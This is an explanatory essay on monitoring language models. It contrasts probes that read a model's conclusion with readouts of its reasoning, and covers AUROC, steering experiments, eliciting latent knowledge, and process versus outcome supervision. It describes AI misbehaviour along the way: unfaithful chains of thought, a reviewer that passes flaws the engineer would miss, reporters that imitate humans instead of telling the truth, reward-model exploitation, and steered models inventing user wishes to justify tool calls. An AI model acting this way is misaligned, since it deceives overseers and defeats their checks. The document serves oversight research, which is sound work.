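# Monitors that reveal a model's conclusion but not its reasoning, and whether they are enough for oversight

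## What a conclusion-only monitor reads and what it leaves out

Companies use language models to write code, answer medical questions and operate other software, and the people responsible for these models want to check their work while it is under way. They can read the text a model produces, and many tools now also read the numbers it computes internally before producing that text. Most of these tools reveal what the model will answer, write or do, but not how it reached that conclusion.

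A conclusion-only monitor gives an *outcome readout*, a measurement of the model's internal state that yields only its conclusion. The conclusion may be a final answer, a word the model will use later in the line, or a verdict such as "lying" or "harmful request". A *process readout* also yields the intermediate steps, which are the values or facts the model works out on the way to its conclusion. Some oversight jobs may need only the conclusion, while others may need the intermediate steps too. We need to know what these tools measure to tell which jobs are which.

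### From text to an answer

A model given the prompt "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" first splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a *hidden state*, or activation.

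*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of what Anthropic's Claude models hold in these vectors, describes the running vector at each position as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The vector encodes little more than the current token at the first layer, but by the last layer it holds enough to predict the next token. The model multiplies this final vector h by a fixed matrix W, its output layer, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

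The model can do the sum within one pass through its layers, without writing any steps, and produce "49" straight after the equals sign. Or it can write "4 + 17 is 21, twice 21 is 42, and 42 plus 7 is 49". Reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer is called a *chain of thought*. Writing out the steps often helps because every token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. Once it has written "21", later passes can use that result.

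### Reading the answer with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's hidden states. To build one for sums, a researcher runs the model on several thousand sums, saves the hidden state at the equals sign from a middle layer, and labels each saved vector with the answer the model gave. The simplest probe is linear. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the answer will exceed 40, it computes a score s = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until high scores go with "yes" and low scores with "no". To predict the exact answer, such as 49, the probe computes one such score for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. Training the probe does not change the monitored model.

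Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used an even simpler method for yes-or-no questions in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They averaged the hidden states that preceded a "yes", averaged those that preceded a "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and a new hidden state scores high if it points that way.

For a probe to work as a monitor, it has to learn about the model, so the researcher has to label each sum with the answer the model gave, even when that answer is wrong. If the labels are the correct answers, the probe learns about the problem instead. This matters because the model's mistakes are a large part of what people want a monitor to catch.

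The researcher then tests the probe on sums it has not seen and compares its accuracy with what guessing would achieve. With five equally likely candidates, guessing gets 20%. But if the target is never the correct candidate, a probe that has learned only to avoid the correct one gets 25%. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, set separate chance levels for this reason. In one of their tests, a probe picked out the final answer 22.1% of the time, when chance was 18.6%. On 353 examples, that difference fell short of the threshold they had fixed in advance.

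The usual measure for yes-or-no monitors is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, the monitor ranks five correctly and gets one wrong (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Medical statisticians judge diagnostic tests in the same way, with sick and healthy people in place of harmful and harmless requests, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains. AUROC measures only how well the monitor ranks cases, not what score should trigger the alarm or how many false alarms will follow.

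Even a high score may reflect the probe more than the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a standard review of the method, describes a control for this, which is to retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels. If the probe still does well, it has memorised its training data. Another control is to train the same probe on a model with random weights. The probe can do well here too, because even random features carry a good deal of information about the input.

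### What 49 leaves out

A probe that has learned to predict final answers gives 49 for the example sum, and that is all it gives. A process readout also gives 21 and 42. (A method called the Jacobian lens did recover 21, 42 and 49 in that order from Claude Opus 4.5, without any written reasoning.)

The model's steps matter even when its answer is right. The readout "49" is equally compatible with a model that multiplied out the bracket and added 8, 34 and 7, and with one that had seen this exact sum in training and recalled the result. These models would behave differently on the next sum. If the readout is 45 instead, the overseer learns that the model is about to make a mistake and can stop it, but needs the steps to see what went wrong. If they were 34, 38 and 45, the model ignored the brackets. It doubled 17, added 4 and then added 7. Somebody who wants to fix the model, or to predict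 which other sums it will get wrong, needs to know these steps and can only guess at them from 45 alone.

A verdict also leaves out the reasons for it. A monitor can score a request 0.97 for "harmful" without identifying the passage or inference that led to the score.

Training more probes, one for 21 and one for 42, closes the gap well enough in arithmetic, where anyone can write down the steps in advance and label them. But a researcher has to choose a property before probing for it, which Belinkov lists as a basic limitation of the method. When a model is deciding whether to approve a loan or how to repair a program, nobody has a list of the intermediate steps, and the ones nobody thought of may matter most. The conclusion is much easier to label, because the researcher can wait for the model's answer and record it.

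### Why people want the conclusion anyway

The most obvious reason to use a probe is cost. The usual alternative is to have another language model read everything the monitored model reads and writes, which can double the bill. A probe uses hidden states the monitored model has already computed, so it adds only the cost of its own arithmetic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing Gemini.

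Probes sometimes do worse than text monitors. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared four probes with two specialised text monitors at detecting harmful responses from a mid-sized open model. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.965 and 0.982, while the text monitors reached 0.995 and 0.996. The probes again needed much less compute, but that saving depends on access to the hidden states, which the developer has and an outside customer who sees only text does not.

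A probe can also read the outcome earlier than a text monitor can, because it can run on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a statement that an expert favours one of the options. According to the summary in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), probes applied before any reasoning appeared predicted whether the model would use the hint as accurately as a language model that had read the entire chain of thought.

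A probe's remaining attraction is that it does not rely on the model's own account of itself. A chain of thought is text the model generates, and it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects many cases of this. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of nearby numbers, but when asked for its method, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. The paper also reports that when researchers inserted the answer into the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

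If a model's written reasoning is unreliable, an overseer can avoid relying on it by probing for the answer instead, but the probe doesn't show how the model reached that answer.

### Decodable, committed and causally used

Suppose a probe reads 49 from the hidden state at the equals sign and passes the controls. The researcher might make three claims about what this result shows, and it is important to distinguish them.

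A good probe score establishes only that the answer is *decodable*, meaning that it can be recovered from the hidden state, whether or not the model uses it. This is the weakest of three possible claims. The score doesn't establish that the model has *committed* to the answer, meaning that further reasoning will no longer change it. Nor does it establish that the signal is *causally used*, meaning that changing it inside the model would change what the model does next in the expected way.

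Commitment concerns what happens later, so testing it means interfering with the reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut a chain of thought short after each sentence and made the model answer immediately, a procedure called *forced answering*. Let p_i be the model's confidence in its top answer after i sentences, so that p_0 is its confidence with no reasoning and p_n its confidence with all of it. They set a threshold halfway between p_0 and p_n. Below the threshold, the model is at a "no-guess" stage. Above it, the model is at a "mid-guess" if its forced answer differs from its eventual answer, and at a "final-guess" if the two agree. The commitment boundary is the sentence at which confidence rises most, as measured by p_i − p_(i−1). In the written-out sum, a model that relied on its written steps might have no guess after "4 + 17 is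 21" and be confident of 49 after "twice 21 is 42", one step before it writes the answer.

An answer can be decodable well before the model is committed to it in this sense. In Anachronisms, one of the tasks Cox and colleagues used, the model decides whether a sentence about a historical event mixes up its periods. In five small models, they could read the eventual answer from the hidden state just before the reasoning began, with AUROCs from 0.988 to 1.000. Yet when they replaced the model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, more than half of the answers flipped in every model.

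Cox and colleagues argue that this is compatible with their view that the answer forms before the reasoning, because whether a model has an answer in advance is a separate question from whether something can later override it. When they deleted the reasoning, at most a fifth of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Their argument seems fair for the model's own reasoning, which would rarely have changed its answer. But a deployed model also reads retrieved documents and users' arguments, and any of these might supply contrary reasoning that does change it. A monitor that had relied on the probe to report "the model has decided" would then be wrong.

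The gap between what can be decoded and what the model causally uses is, if anything, wider. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small models from scratch to report the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The textbook method is to compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after division by B. The models got 99.83% of held-out cases right, and linear probes recovered the intermediate quantities almost perfectly from the hidden states at the position of D. These results are consistent with the textbook method but don't show that the models use it.

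Darade and Thorat then tested this by *patching*, which means replacing part of a model's internal state with its counterpart from another run. They replaced the information that the output positions read from the position of D. If that information included the quotient N/B^D, patching from a run with a different N or B should have changed the answer. It never did. When the other run differed only in D, the model switched to that run's answer 99.84% of the time. So the quotient could be read at the position of D, but the output used only D from there. Much of this readability existed before training, which is the random-weights problem again.

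The experiment concerns one route through small, specialised models, and the authors did not fully work out how the output positions combine N, B and D at the end, where the models may use something like a quotient. But the result bears directly on process readouts. If a probe had found 21 and 42 inside a model doing the example sum, it would have shown only that those numbers were decodable. To show that the model used the 21 to calculate its answer, someone would have to change the 21 and see the answer change.

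Whether a model uses a signal can depend on the task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment where a Claude model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers could read the word "Spanish" from its hidden states whatever they asked it to do. When they swapped that signal for "French", the model said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently also represented the language in some other form, which it used for writing. A monitor reading the original signal would have reported the passage's language correctly in every task, but anyone who concluded that this signal was producing the Spanish continuation would have been wrong.

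## Deciding what the monitor has to tell you

A readout can be good for one job and misleading for another, as with the "Spanish" signal, so whoever builds a monitor has to first decide what they need to learn from it.

Overseers need different things from a monitor. They may want to stop a harmful output, catch a lie, or get early warning of what the model is about to do. After a failure, they want to find the cause, and before they deploy a model, they want to predict how it will handle untested inputs. A person who has lost a loan or a job because of a model's decision may ask them to justify it. Developers also need feedback to train on.

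### A test of sufficiency

A conclusion is enough for a question if, given the input and the conclusion, learning the steps would not change the answer to that question. In symbols, let X be the input, C the conclusion, S the steps and Q the answer to the overseer's question. The conclusion is sufficient when

P(Q | X, C, S) = P(Q | X, C)

for all the steps that could have led from X to C. The probabilities here are the overseer's. With unlimited time, an overseer could follow every multiplication inside the model and work out S from X, and then the steps would never be news. Nobody can do that, so in practice they often are.

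The easiest way to apply the test is to look for two runs with the same input and conclusion but different steps, where the overseer would answer the question differently. One such pair shows that the conclusion is not enough. An overseer who only has to make a decision needs the steps only if they could change that decision. For example, if a monitor estimates the chance of harm at 0.97, and seeing the steps could only move the estimate to 0.93 or 0.99, an overseer who blocks everything above 0.9 doesn't need to see them.

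A readout of what the model is about to output is enough to stop a harmful output only if the overseer can recognise the harm. If a user asks for a way to make a nerve agent and the readout shows that the model is about to supply one, the overseer should block it, whatever the reasoning was. But if the output is 400 lines of code with a flaw that lets an intruder in, the overseer may not notice the flaw. Learning that the model had worked out how to hide it would immediately change their decision about whether to block the code. When the overseer can't recognise the harm, they also need to see the model's own conclusion about whether the code is safe.

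To catch a lie, a monitor also has to reveal what the model believes. If the model believes "no" but says "yes", a probe that reads the belief can expose the mismatch. A probe that predicts the model's answer would miss it, because it gives "yes" whether or not the model believes it. Overseers can usually tell from the input whether the mismatch has an innocent explanation, such as a request to play a character in a story, so they don't need to know how the model came to believe "no".

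For early warning, an overseer needs to know what the model is going to do. Once the model has committed to a conclusion, knowing that conclusion is almost by definition enough. Before then, knowing the model's reasoning can improve the prediction. For example, a coding agent might be leaning towards deleting a folder because it assumes that a backup exists. An overseer who knew about this assumption, and knew that the agent was going to check it, would think deletion less likely than one who knew only that the agent was leaning towards it.

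Finding the cause of an error fails the test outright. The model in the example got 45 by ignoring the brackets, but it would also have got 45 if it had respected them and added 4 and 17 to make 19. The two faults need different remedies.

Knowing only the model's conclusion usually isn't enough to justify a decision either. Two runs might refuse the same loan applicant, one because of her debts and the other because of her postcode. The lender can sometimes defend the refusal without knowing which reason the model used, by showing that her income falls below a published minimum. But that won't satisfy an applicant who suspects discrimination and wants to know what the model relied on.

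### Two reviewers who agree on 990 files

Predicting behaviour on new inputs fails the test in a more troublesome way, because the missing information may not show up in any case the overseer has seen. For example, two models might review code. Reviewer A rejects a file if it contains a flaw, while Reviewer B rejects a file if the engineer in charge would find a flaw. The engineer labels 1,000 files, and both models review them.

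| Files | Number | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Engineer's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 900 | pass | pass | pass |
| Obvious flaw | 90 | reject | reject | reject |
| Hidden flaw | 10 | reject | pass | pass |

A perfect readout of each reviewer's conclusion would reproduce these columns before the reviewer wrote anything. The columns are identical on 990 files, so even a perfect readout couldn't distinguish the two models there. An overseer who ran both models on every file and compared the results would find the ten files where they differ and could investigate them.

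This depends on having both models and the right files. A random sample of 50 files misses all ten about 60% of the time, and the overseer would have to sample roughly 260 for a 95% chance of including at least one. An overseer who has only one of the models and scores it against the engineer's labels is in an even worse position. Reviewer A finds the hidden flaws but gets the lower score, because it matches the engineer on 990 of the 1,000 files while Reviewer B matches on all of them.

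The share of files with hidden flaws may also rise above 1%. If attackers learn that such flaws get through, they will submit little else, and two models that agreed on 99% of the test set will then disagree on nearly every file the attackers submit.

An accurate process readout could distinguish the two reviewers on an ordinary file. It might show Reviewer A tracing whether a user's input reaches the database unchecked, and Reviewer B estimating what the engineer will notice. That would be evidence of how each reviewer would handle future files. The overseer would still have to tell a signal for "flawed" from a signal for "looks flawed to the engineer", and the two signals agree on most files.

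### Eliciting latent knowledge

The best-known source of this argument is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and another searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these videos look good only because the actions tamper with the camera. The first part must represent the tampering somehow, since it correctly predicts the misleading video, and the problem is to extract that knowledge.

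The obvious approach is to attach a "reporter", an extra output that uses the prediction model's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. A reporter that translates the information in that computation into answers would stay honest. But a reporter that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video gives the same answers on every training case, so training does not favour the honest one. Their answers differ when the tampering is too good for a person to spot. If the labellers make mistakes, the reporter that imitates them scores better, because it copies the mistakes.

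A reporter is similar to a probe, so the same problem can affect the monitor. An overseer might try to catch Reviewer B by training a probe to detect "this file has a flaw". If the engineer supplies the labels, the probe may instead detect "the engineer will object", in which case it will miss the same ten files.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes counterexamples to each of the main families. One proposal was that training might rule out the imitator by penalising sudden switches in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief raises a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. An honest reporter's answers would barely change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, while the imitator would switch from "stolen"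 to "safe". The counterexample is a prediction model that stores facts as sentences. Inserting "not" hardly alters such a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter would switch suddenly as well.

These counterexamples describe what training could produce but don't establish that it usually would. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI system itself considers most probable, and they prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training cases. This holds even if all the feedback given in training is correct. The theorem likewise doesn't establish how likely failure is, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model. Friedl and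 colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to provide feedback.

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) made a more general argument in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, written for the research organisation Ought. The outcomes of long-range forecasts and policy decisions arrive too late to check against, so people can judge only the process. Engineers had no record of similar launches to go on, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun also thought that systems trained on outcomes would eventually learn to game the measure of success. But they conceded that in image recognition and language processing, systems trained end to end on results had beaten systems built from understandable parts.

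### What happened when people trained on conclusions alone

Of the jobs a monitor could do, researchers have the most direct evidence about training feedback. *Outcome supervision* gives a model feedback only on its final result, while *process supervision* gives feedback on each step. The experiments on these methods use written steps, and Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) warned in their own study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, that such steps may differ from what the model computes internally.

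They used grade-school word problems. For outcome supervision, they had a model write many solutions, kept the ones that ended in the right number, and trained the model on those. For process supervision, they trained it on solutions written by people. The two versions got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Human raters then checked the solutions with right answers and found mistaken steps in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model and 11.4% of those from the process-trained one. In one solution, the model correctly reached 12 masks for two days after writing that there are "2 days in a day". The raters' percentages are rough, since the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if only one did.

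So the conclusion was enough for a developer who wants right answers and can check them, but not for one who wants sound reasoning. But Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scores another model's solutions, to predict only whether the final answer would be right. Its scores agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time, and with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspected this was because recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They expected the result to hold less well outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For instance, a model that manipulates its users may raise their reported satisfaction.

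Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger advantage for process supervision on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps and trained a reward model to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. It picked a correct one for 78.2% of test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. The two had learned from different data, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment with identical solutions, using their large reward model in place of human labellers, and step labels still gave better results. One problem with outcome labels was that they marked a right answer as correct even when the reasoning was wrong. Lightman and colleagues gave most weight to a different explanation, that a wrong final answer shows that a long solution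 contains a mistake but not where.

The team behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, tried process supervision, which rewards individual reasoning steps, but gave it up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they found it hard to define a step, hard to judge whether one was correct, and impossible to stop the model from exploiting the judge. The *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) report describes similar exploitation of a reward model for helpfulness. Yet *DeepSeekMath-V2*, published later in 2025, described a model trained with a verifier that looks for faults in proofs, to get past the limits of rewarding final answers.

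Two theoretical results on outcome and process supervision are compatible, though they sound opposed. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, if the training data cover the possibilities well enough, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an advantage for process supervision of about n/ln n for a chain of n steps, or 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100. This advantage fits within a polynomial factor because n/ln n is smaller than n, but it still matters to anyone paying for labels.

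Whether outcome rewards produce sound reasoning seems to depend on how closely the outcome is tied to the steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that these rewards encourage correct reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some support, since a small model trained on 3,200 solutions, each labelled only by outcome, became good at locating errors in mathematical reasoning. The paper attributes this partly to the fact that wrong steps in mathematics usually lead to a wrong answer.

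In other settings, the answer is less closely tied to the written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model with outcome rewards on 40 varied tasks. They cut its reasoning short at each point to measure how much the answer depended on it. They also measured how well another model could recover the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy improved, but the answer's dependence on the reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and the other model's ability to recover the answer fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had gained more than 50 points. On many of the other tasks, the model learned just as well without written reasoning.

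Even in mathematics, a model can reach the right answer without deriving it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions that jump to the right result in this way. They asked a small model for its 64 most likely answers with no reasoning allowed. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had made such a jump, against 63% of those where its reasoning was unsound in other ways. They take this as a sign that it had partly memorised the answers. They also tested larger models on 32 problems where every right answer they had checked from the small model rested on unsound reasoning. GPT-5 got 29 right, 4 of them through unsound reasoning, and o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of them through unsound reasoning. The problems were picked to provoke this, so these shares are a poor guide to ordinary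 use, but an overseer who saw only the answers would have marked the unsound solutions correct too.

### The case for settling for a verdict

All this may overstate what an overseer needs. A model harms people through its outputs and actions, and the diamond's owner would be content with a truthful "no" when asking whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues agree, since evaluators who hear "no" can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked. They ask for a trustworthy verdict and treat an explanation as optional.

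Other people also have to find the evidence convincing. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that proof of a model's bad intentions must rest at least partly on behaviour. Internal reasoning that looks malign could count, but mainly if it also predicts what the model does. On this view, an alarming intermediate step is weak grounds for withdrawing a model if it never affects the model's actions.

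Accounts of a model's reasoning can also mislead. On 18 of the 40 tasks that Yu and colleagues studied, cutting the trained model's reasoning short made almost no difference to its answer. The written reasoning on those tasks explained an answer the model had effectively already settled on. Readouts of hidden steps don't depend on the model's own account, but they recover only some of the steps. An overseer who has to decide whether to block something should prefer a verdict that is right 99 times in 100 to an account of the reasoning that is right 70 times in 100.

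An accurate verdict might even help developers fix a model. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that if developers could reliably catch a model lying during safety tests, they could find failures, change the training and try again. But the paper says it would still be risky to deploy an untrusted model with lie detection as the only safeguard. How well current deception probes work is a separate question.

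These arguments are persuasive about using a monitor, but less so about choosing one. An overseer doesn't need the reasoning steps each time the monitor raises an alarm. But the 99 in 100 figure comes from one set of cases, with labels from one source, and Reviewer B would have scored 100 on them. Before relying on the figure elsewhere, the overseer needs either hard cases where the truth is known independently, such as files with deliberately planted flaws, or some knowledge of what the monitor responds to.

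## Predicting the answer before any reasoning is written

A probe that reads a model's conclusion at the end of the prompt gives the earliest warning. It may also show that the model settled on its answer before writing any reasoning, in which case that reasoning didn't produce the answer. Cox and colleagues looked in small open models for answers settled this early and then tried to change them.

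### Averaging and subtracting

The experiments used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and gave each model four kinds of yes-or-no question. Anachronisms asks whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a man at the battle of Iwo Jima talking into his iPhone. Sports Understanding asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, and Social Chemistry asks whether an action is appropriate. Logical Deduction gives clues about the order of three objects, such as books on a shelf, and asks whether a statement about them is plausible. Each task had 500 questions for building the probe and another 500 for testing it.

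Their probe is the difference between two averages of hidden states. The researchers let the model reason as usual on each training question, recorded its answer, and took the hidden state h at the last token before the reasoning:

μ_yes = average of h over the questions the model went on to answer "yes"

μ_no = average of h over the questions the model went on to answer "no"

The direction is v = μ_yes − μ_no, which points from "no" towards "yes". To score a new question, they computed the cosine similarity between its hidden state and v:

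score = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The score depends only on the angle between the two vectors and ranges from −1, when they point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point the same way.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If μ_yes is (3, 1) and μ_no is (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). A new hidden state of (4, 1) scores 7/9.22, or about 0.76, while (1, 3) scores −1/7.07, or about −0.14. The probe therefore ranks the first question as more likely to be a "yes". Because the method only takes averages and tunes no weights, it can memorise less of its training data than a trained classifier can.

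### Where the answer is readable

Most AUROCs were above 0.9, and those on Anachronisms and Social Chemistry were close to 1. On Logical Deduction, the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most, AUROCs were only 0.69 to 0.88.

This contrast makes sense if the model can judge some questions in a single pass through its layers but has to work through others step by step. An iPhone at Iwo Jima is an obvious anachronism, but working out the order of three books takes a few steps, so there may be no answer to read yet at the end of the prompt. The early readout an overseer gets is therefore weakest on the questions where the model depends most on its reasoning.

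A low score doesn't prove that the model needs to write its steps down, though. When Cox and colleagues deleted the reasoning, no model changed more than 20% of its Logical Deduction answers, presumably because the models could work out the answer at the later tokens, where they had to produce it. The prompts in this test also kept their worked examples, which may have made it easier than the test of how much reasoning improves accuracy.

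The high scores also need checking, because the answer might be predictable from the question's text alone. A classifier without access to the model's hidden states could learn that sentences that mention modern gadgets tend to be anachronistic. Cox and colleagues didn't compare their probes with such a classifier.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) did make this comparison on a different task. The model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent. When the model reasoned before deciding, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the text scored 0.631, and the difference was well within the margin of error. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976.

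Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide at once, without reasoning. A probe at the end of its prompt scored 0.997, against 0.621 for the text alone. The low early score therefore wasn't simply a failure of the method, since the probe could find a decision at that position when the model had made one. In the reasoning version, it found almost nothing beyond what could be predicted from the conversation text. The test covers one model and synthetic conversations, but the comparison is easy to run, and a high score is hard to interpret without it. The probe may have learned only which questions tend to get a "yes", in which case it will be least reliable when the model is about to give an unusual answer.

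### Pushing the model towards the other answer

Even a probe that beats the text classifier establishes only that the answer is decodable. To find out whether the direction v affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's hidden states while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, with positive values pushing towards "yes" and negative values towards "no". The researchers pushed the model towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly. As a control, they pushed equally hard in directions at right angles to v, since any large disturbance might change some answers.

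In most combinations of model and task, steering along v flipped substantially more answers than the control did. An earlier version of the paper, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reported flips in over 50% of cases, while the current version reports only that steering often flips answers. These results show that changing the signal changes the model's answer in the expected direction, which decoding alone could not show.

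The reasoning that accompanied the flipped answers was often bad. Asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, one Qwen model originally said no. Under steering, it described telling on people as whistleblowing, called it commendable and said yes, which follows logically but from a false premise. A Gemma model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then contradicted this by declaring it implausible that they were.

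Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the flipped responses by whether they contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed. In a random sample of 200, 47 had false premises that supported the wrong answer, 40 had true premises that didn't support it, and 108 had both faults. GPT-5-mini judged the remaining five sound, which must be a mistake, as every answer was wrong. The large group with both faults, including one response that used the made-up word "choyevness", suggests that steering works partly by damaging the model's ability to reason. But general damage can't be the whole explanation, since steering equally hard in other directions flipped fewer answers.

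It is less clear what v represents. When the researchers multiplied it by the model's output layer to see which tokens it makes more likely, the results were mostly noise but included "impossible" for Anachronisms and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" for Social Chemistry. They suggest that v may stand for a general concept such as implausibility rather than for "my answer is no". That concept would then settle the answer once it is active in the context of a particular question. If so, a monitor built on v might get the answer backwards when someone rephrases the question so that the correct answer for an implausible sentence is "yes".

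Steering with v might change the answer only indirectly, by changing the reasoning the model writes. For example, steering towards "implausible" might make the model treat everything as doubtful, including true premises, and then reason faithfully from those doubts. Cox and colleagues reply that this can't explain the lime example. The reasoning there still supported the original answer, so steering must have changed the answer in some other way.

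That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because steering that continues while the model writes also acts on the hidden states that produce the final "yes" or "no". It could flip the answer there, regardless of the model's state at the end of the prompt. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the direction influences the answer, but weaker evidence that the state before the reasoning determines the answer in an ordinary run. Changing the hidden state only at the last prompt token would test the second claim more directly.

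### Models trained to reason

Developers train reasoning models to work through problems at length before answering, so these models' answers might depend more on what they write. Cox and colleagues tested one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Its AUROCs were considerably lower than the other models' on every task except Anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any of its answers, even on Anachronisms. The researchers suspect that such models mostly decide on their answers while writing out their reasoning.

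Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got much stronger results from two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of tools, such as a weather service, and decided whether to call one. A linear probe predicted that decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. Some prompts listed no tools, which made the decision obvious from the prompt and may account for part of this score.

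They then steered the models with the same difference of averages that Cox and colleagues used. At the strongest setting, this flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. A vector of similar size taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

In one case, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play songs. When steered towards calling a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered responses with the originals. On one benchmark, they agreed on 58 cases where steering Qwen3-4B had produced a new tool call. In 53 of these, they found that the model had made up facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call.

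The disagreement about reasoning models may be smaller than it looks. Esakkiraja and colleagues could also read tool decisions early in GPT-OSS 20B, but they left it out of their steering tests because its architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, needs a different technique. The lack of steering results for this model may therefore reflect the method. The tasks also differ. A model can judge immediately whether a volume control can play a song, as in the iPhone example.

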